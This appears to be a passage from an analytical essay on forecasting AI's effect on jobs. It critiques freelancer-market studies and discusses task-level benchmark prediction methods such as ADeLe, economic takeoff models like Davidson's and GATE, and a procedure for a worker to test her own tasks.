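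The earnings estimates are easy to misread because freelancers had no job in about four out of five months. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers must have added something to each figure before taking logarithms. Going from no work to a single job then counts as an enormous percentage rise. A typical job for the matched web developers paid about $600, and going from nothing to $600 raises the logarithm by about 6.4. The estimated effect of 0.51 could therefore come from about eight more working months in every hundred, with no change in what a job paid. That is a real gain, but it doesn't mean web developers earned 66.5% more money. When Qiao and colleagues built the comparison group by another method, the estimates shrank to a rise of 23% for web developers and a fall of 15% for translators.

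The choice of construction design as the comparison group is a bigger problem. The researchers repeated the analysis for 11 more markets and found losses in business writing and in language tutoring and interpretation, but gains in the other nine. Photographers, for example, took on an estimated 24% more jobs, and a chatbot seems unlikely to have helped them that much. A simpler explanation is that construction design had a bad 2023 for reasons unrelated to chatbots, which would make every other market look better than it was. Web developers gained much less than photographers, so they would probably have appeared to lose work if photographers had been the comparison group.

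### The inflection-point model

Qiao and colleagues explain the opposite results with a model in which AI helps freelancers up to some level of ability and hurts them beyond it. AI can do a share *a* of the tasks in a job. This reduces a freelancer's cost of doing the job from *c* to (1 − *a*)*c*, but it also reduces demand, *S*(*a*), because some clients use AI instead of hiring anyone. With *n* identical freelancers competing, and *b* measuring how fast the price falls as they offer more work, each does

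q = (S(a) − (1 − a)c) / (b(n + 1))

jobs. As *a* rises, *q* rises if the saving in cost, *c*, is larger than the loss of demand, and falls if it is smaller. Qiao and colleagues assume that demand falls slowly at first and then faster as more clients learn to trust AI. There is then exactly one level of *a* at which the two effects balance, which they call the inflection point. On this account, ChatGPT was already past the point for translation and had not reached it for web development.

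Some invented numbers show how the curve behaves. Let *c* be 40, let demand be 100 − 50*a*², and let *b*(*n* + 1) be 10. Each freelancer does 6 jobs without AI, 6.8 when AI can do 40% of the tasks, 6 again at 80%, and 5 when AI can do everything. Near the inflection point, an improvement in AI makes almost no difference to a freelancer, and further on it does more and more harm. The model therefore explains why the same technology might help one group and hurt another, but it would predict a gradual turn if AI improved steadily. In Qiao and colleagues' data, the suddenness came from ChatGPT's release, which put a capable model in front of a hundred million people within a few months, free and in a form anyone could use.

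They tested the model by treating the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 as a second step. The table gives each step's estimated effect on the logarithm of jobs per month, where 0.10 is roughly a 10% rise.

| Market | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Further effect of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | −0.074 | −0.025 |
| Business writing | −0.045 | −0.043 |
| Web development | +0.061 | +0.001 |
| Financial planning | +0.100 | −0.032 |
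| Information security | +0.106 | −0.064 |
| Photography | +0.139 | +0.094 |

Under the model, a market cannot go from losses to gains as AI improves, and none of the 13 markets did. This is limited support for the model, because only three markets had losses after the first step and so could have broken the rule. Four markets went from gains to losses, which is consistent with the model. The second effect was too small to distinguish from zero in customer service and legal work, and only marginally significant in financial planning and information security.

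Web development in 2023 is the clearest case here of scores rising with little effect on the work. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored 126, while the versions of GPT-3.5 released later that year scored 113 and 118. That gap equals more than a year of progress at the pace of the time, yet web developers' jobs and earnings hardly changed after GPT-4's release in March. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4 was at first available only to paying customers, so freelancers who did not subscribe got no benefit from it.

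Other studies agree about translation and disagree about web development. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes work by Liu and co-authors, who found that writing and translation jobs shrank after ChatGPT's release, and that demand fell faster than the number of freelancers. It also describes an analysis of another leading platform, where job posts for writing fell by 30% and posts for software and web development by 21%, compared with posts for manual work.

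The 21% fall and the gain that Qiao and colleagues found may both be real. Clients could have stopped posting small jobs that they could now do with ChatGPT, while established developers took on more of what remained. But the studies also used different comparison groups, and if construction design, the comparison for web development, did badly in 2023, the gain in web development may not have been real. Either way, the effect varied among freelancers. Qiao and colleagues found that web developers in the United States tended to benefit more than those elsewhere, and that experienced translators seemed more likely to leave the market than beginners.

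## What an aggregate trend can forecast about impact

Many programmers changed how they worked within a few weeks of using the models of late 2025. Someone who had extended the benchmark trend line that summer would have predicted those models' scores about right, but would have had no warning of this change.

People use trend lines to forecast the score, how many tasks AI will do well enough to be worth handing over, and which tasks those will be. The score is by far the easiest to forecast. Epoch AI's index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. *EdgeBench* forecast the rest of its average trend to within about a point, although scores on many of the individual tasks stalled and jumped.

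Forecasting how many tasks will become worth handing to AI takes more information than the trend in the average score. Suppose the average on a benchmark of 100 tasks will rise from 50% to 60% over the next year. If AI always passes or always fails each task, ten more tasks will become worth handing over. If AI instead goes from passing every task half the time to passing every task 60% of the time, the number depends on the success rate a user needs. All 100 tasks will become worth handing over for a user who needs 55%, but none will for a user who needs 70%. The forecaster therefore also needs to know how sharply success rates rise on individual tasks and how widely the thresholds where they rise are spread.

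Mertens and colleagues project that models will pass 88% to 97% of the time on most text-based office tasks by 2030, but that score alone doesn't determine how useful the models will be to a worker. Suppose the score is 93% and a worker's job has 20 tasks. If AI always passes 93% of tasks and always fails the rest, there is a 77% chance that her job includes at least one task it can't do. If it passes each task 93% of the time, it can help with all 20, but about one output in 14 is bad and she has to catch it.

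### Twenty tasks in one job

In the version where AI always passes or always fails a given task, it fails 50 of the 100 tasks today and will start passing ten of those within the year. Each task it fails today therefore has a 20% chance of being one it starts passing. If an occupation depends on 20 tasks that AI currently fails, its workers should expect AI to start passing four of them during the year.

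The result is likely to be further from four if the tasks cross together. If they cross independently, the chance that none does is 0.8^20, or about 1%. If all 20 depend on the same missing ability, there is an 80% chance that none crosses and a 20% chance that all do. The table also includes an intermediate case, where the tasks fall into four groups of five and each group depends on a different missing ability.

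| How the tasks cross | Expected number | None cross | Ten or more cross | All twenty cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4 | 1% | 0.3% | Almost impossible |
| In four separate groups of five | 4 | 41% | 18% | 0.2% |
| All together | 4 | 80% | 20% | 20% |

The benchmark average rises by the same ten points in each row. In a country with 500 such occupations that change independently of one another, about six would see no change if the tasks within each occupation also cross independently, and most of the others would change a little. If the tasks within each occupation cross together, about 400 occupations would see no change and 100 would have all 20 tasks cross in one year. A government would prepare quite differently for these two outcomes.

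Even if the forecaster knew that exactly four of the 20 tasks would cross the threshold, there would be 4,845 possible sets of four. The trend gives no reason to expect one set over another, so it can't help a bookkeeper decide whether to specialise in payroll or tax.

The 20% is itself a guess, based on the assumption that the occupation's tasks resemble the failing tasks the benchmark's designers chose. If the benchmark is mostly software tasks, a bookkeeper has little reason to trust that estimate.

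### From computing power to single questions

Researchers have tried to predict success on particular questions, at first by extending the scaling laws for loss. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied why this mostly didn't work. They tested five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely each family's results on each question tracked the computation used in training.

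For about 90% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between training computation and the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer was above 0.75. When the researchers rescaled this probability to compare it with the other answer options, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

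Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, with the rest spread over other text, and therefore answers correctly. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%, so it gets the question wrong even though it is twice as likely to produce the right answer. A forecaster would have to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change, and nobody had a scaling law for those.

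Partial credit didn't fix this. The Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, tracked computation about as poorly as the rescaled probabilities did. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite work finding that individual tasks are hard to predict, while an average over dozens of benchmarks follows a clearer trend. For someone who wants to forecast performance on one task, averaging removes the variation between tasks that they need to know about.

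The models in that study are small and old, and its multiple-choice format is unusual because a wrong option can spoil the result, which can't happen in a bookkeeping task with no list of options. But the difficulty of using a smooth quantity to predict whether a model will get one item right is general, and later researchers have instead started by describing what each item demands.

### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

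The best-developed attempt is ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels). Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote rubrics for 18 scales (*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, 2025). Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and working out what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and its volume, meaning how long it would take a competent person. Each rubric describes levels from 0, where the question doesn't need the ability, to 5 and above. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks.

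A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it passes half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher than that level. This corresponds to the task threshold, but is defined for a model instead of a task. In an example from the paper, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question demands 4, and its higher ability on the third scale doesn't make up for the gap.

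The volume scale separates two kinds of difficulty that benchmarks often mix. Ten easy additions, marked correct only if all ten are right, require no more arithmetic skill than one, but they create more chances for error, as a chain of steps does. The volume scale measures this second kind of difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, using a question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The last column converts each score into mistakes on 20 tasks, assuming that the AI passes half of them and that the predictions for passes and failures follow bell curves of equal width.

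| What the predictor had to judge | AUROC | Tasks out of 20 sorted wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 5 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 5 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 6 |
| Anything, using only the model's average score | 0.50 | 10 |

This improves on the average score, but a bookkeeper still couldn't use it to identify which four tasks will cross the threshold. Her work doesn't look much like any of the 20 benchmarks, so 0.75 is the most relevant figure. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the predictions were also least accurate for reasoning models, the type she would be most likely to use.

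Microsoft helped develop the method, and its article *ADeLe* gives a more favorable figure of about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure is probably the AUROC, which isn't the percentage of predictions that are right. In the 2025 paper, the two models' AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, and 0.85 and 0.84 on unfamiliar ones.

All of this predicts what an existing model will do once someone has run it on the ADeLe questions. Forecasting which tasks models will be able to do next year also requires forecasting their abilities. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, plotted 21 models by release date and found close to straight-line progress on nearly every group of scales. If that continued, a forecaster could estimate when models would be able to do each kind of task. Suppose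 closing a client's books demands level 3 in quantitative reasoning and level 5 in volume, and the best model is at 6 and 4. If the best model's volume level rises by half a level a year, it will take about two years to reach a 50% success rate, however much quantitative reasoning improves.

Such a date isn't reliable yet. The first version of ADeLe has no questions above level 5, and the best models are already past 5 on every group of scales, so their scores come from questions that are mostly too easy for them. The questions are text only, with no tools, while the bookkeeper's AI would open files and use accounting software. The method for scoring abilities also treats a question at level 5 on one scale and 2 on the rest the same as a question at level 5 on all of them, although the second must usually be harder.

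The ADeLe Team acknowledges that AI has advanced since the questions were assembled, and has asked other researchers to help build newer versions. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to link the levels to the abilities of the world's population, so that each level would show how many people could do the task. The Policy Lab, in its post, judged that extrapolation too fragile to use.

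### What workers say their tasks need

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, applied the idea to jobs. Rating every real task on the demand scales would take too long, so they asked 410 workers to pick the five most important activities in their jobs. For each activity, the workers chose five mental abilities and divided 100 points among them. The researchers estimated the abilities of six Google and OpenAI models from about 19,500 benchmark questions. A model's suitability for an activity is the average of its abilities, weighted by the workers' points.

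The resulting score can rank activities and models, but it isn't a success rate. The points reflect how much an ability matters, not how much of it the work requires. Planning may get 30 points for both a weekly rota and a corporate merger. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot.

The survey offers some evidence on whether tasks become feasible at the same time. For nearly every activity, workers gave the most weight to the same few abilities, including planning, language and working memory. Planning actions was also among the models' weakest abilities, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on it against 2.37 for the runner-up, a gap of nearly two demand levels. If weak planning is holding back many tasks in a job, one release could bring a good number of them within reach at once. This is suggestive at best, because the tasks may need quite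 different amounts of planning, which would spread out when they become feasible, and the benchmark questions didn't separate planning cleanly from the other abilities.

### Thresholds in economic models

An economist can forecast total output without knowing which tasks AI can do, provided the estimate of how many it can do is right. In two well-known economic models, that number depends on effective compute, which is the computation used to train an AI model, adjusted upward for better algorithms. Each task has a threshold of effective compute, and the share of tasks AI can do is the share of thresholds it has passed. This share follows a cumulative distribution, as a benchmark score does, but it covers tasks across the whole economy.

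Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate all of them. The answer depends heavily on how much more effective compute the second milestone requires than the first. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times more, or four orders of magnitude, with a plausible range of one to eight.

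Davidson says the evidence for that factor is weak. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more steps of that size might cover the distance, which gives about five orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from the relation between brain size and IQ gives about two. Trends in benchmark scores suggested that language models would master some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less computation than others. Only the benchmark estimate concerns how much the computation AI needs varies from task to task, and Davidson expected economic tasks to be more varied than benchmarks.

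In a simple calculation where AI doesn't speed up its own development, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing four orders takes eight years. Crossing two would take two or three years, because developers could cover much of that distance quickly by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to one training run. Davidson's full model, in which AI speeds up research and the economy, gives about five years for the best guess. When Davidson varied all the uncertain inputs together, the median was 2.9 years, but one simulation in ten gave less than 0.8 years and one in ten more than 12.5. The spread of thresholds is one of the uncertain inputs, and nobody had measured it.

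*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of the economy, borrows Davidson's gap and draws a straight line across it. The share of tasks AI can do is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C / C₀) / log(T / C₀),

where C is effective compute, f₀ is the share AI can do today, C₀ is the compute at which the share starts to rise, and T is the compute at which it reaches 100%. Because the line is straight on a logarithmic scale, the thresholds are spread evenly over it. If f₀ is 10% and the gap is four orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in compute adds 22.5 percentage points. With a gap of eight it adds about 11, and with a gap of one it adds all 90.

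Epoch AI chose the straight line because it is easy to work with, but the simulation can use any other shape. Users set the size of the gap. Only the starting share is based on data, since Epoch picks the value that makes the simulated economy spend as much on computing as the real one does. So the smooth rise in automation in *GATE* is an assumption. If a single ability such as planning were holding back a fifth of all tasks, the true line would have a step.

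In *GATE*, people may keep doing a task that AI could do, because running the AI uses computing power and the total supply is limited. Harder tasks need exponentially more computing power. A model can do some tasks beyond its training level by computing for longer, which takes even more. A bookkeeper's task could therefore move from people to AI because chips got cheaper, in a year when no benchmark score changed.

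The effect on output then depends on how much the remaining human tasks slow down the rest. Under Davidson's formula, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³, where the higher figure assumes unlimited AI labour and a middling guess about bottlenecks. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by 1.25 to about 2. Automating half multiplies it by 2 to 8, a fourfold range even when the share of automated tasks is known exactly.

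*GATE* represents tasks as points on a line from 0 to 1, ordered by difficulty, without specifying which point corresponds to a given task, such as bank reconciliation. This is a reasonable simplification for a model of world output, but forecasting the future of an occupation requires information that is also missing from the benchmark trend.

### A procedure for one job

Someone with a particular job in mind can collect that information by testing the job's own tasks. Say the bookkeeper's job has 20.

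She lists her tasks and the hours each one takes, then sets aside those where something other than output quality stops her using AI. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of how far people can delegate tasks to AI agents, records four such barriers. The task may need someone physically present, the law may require a person to do it or sign for it, it may depend on trust built face to face, or the AI may lack access to the necessary systems. A client who wants to meet her in person will still want that after the next release, so she can't use the trend in scores to predict when she will start using AI for that work.

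For every other task she sets a bar and a break-even rate. The MIT study's nine-point scale is a good model for the bar. She might accept a 7 for her own working notes and insist on an 8 for anything a client sees. Recording the grade as well as the pass or fail gives her earlier warning of improvement, because a task's grades can climb from 3 to 6 over a year while its pass rate stays at zero. She works out the break-even rate from her own times, and raises it for tasks where she is likely to miss serious errors.

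Then she collects ten past examples of each task, with answers she trusts, and keeps them private so that they don't end up in training data. She runs them on each new model, and on a few older ones that are still available so that she has some history from the first day. If grading takes five minutes per example, 200 examples take about 17 hours per model. She can reduce this by starting with three examples of each task and continuing only if the model passes at least one. A model with a 60% success rate on a task would fail all three only about 6% of the time.

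Ten examples give a rough estimate of the pass rate. Seven passes out of ten are consistent with a true rate of about 40% to 90%. That is enough to conclude that a task with a break-even rate of 25% is worth handing over and that one with a break-even rate of 95% isn't yet. Ten examples are too few to decide for a task with a break-even rate of 70%.

After a few releases she can check whether her tasks tend to cross together. Suppose five of the 20 have crossed over four releases. If they crossed independently and each release was equally likely, the chance that all five would cross at the same release is 1 in 256. So if they did, they probably had something in common, such as starting from scanned documents, and reading the old failures may show what it was. She should then look for shared obstacles among the tasks that still fail, and plan for tasks that share one to cross together.

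The aggregate trend helps only at this point, by showing roughly when tasks will reach break-even. Take another five tasks that have been improving together. A model that scored 160 on Epoch's index passed 10 of 50 attempts at them, and one that scored 166 passed 20 of 50. The log-odds of passing rose by 0.98 over those six points. Reaching a break-even rate of 60% requires a further rise of 0.81, which is about five more points on the index at the same rate. If the index rises 14 points a year, that takes a little over four months.

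With so few attempts, that date is very uncertain. The true gain in log-odds could plausibly be anything from 0.09 to 1.9, which puts the crossing between two months and four years away. Each further release narrows the range. For tasks that every model has failed on every attempt, she has no slope to extend. The best she can do is use a base rate, such as the 20% a year in the earlier example, and remember that a group of tasks may cross all at once.

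The procedure can also fail in ways that more testing won't fix. Old examples become less like her current work, especially if she changes how she works to suit the AI. Tasks that improved together in the past may stop doing so once their shared obstacle is gone. If the trend on the index speeds up or slows down, every date she has worked out from it will be wrong in the same direction.

Grading four releases a year would take the bookkeeper nearly 70 hours, which is too much for one person to spend on forecasting her own job. A firm with 50 bookkeepers could easily manage it, as could a professional body that shares the results. Grading ten examples of each of the 11,768 tasks on the MIT group's list, at five minutes per example, would take about 9,800 hours per model, or five people working for a year. Most office tasks would take longer than five minutes to grade properly, and the graders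 would have to know the occupations, but a national statistics office could pay for several times that much work.
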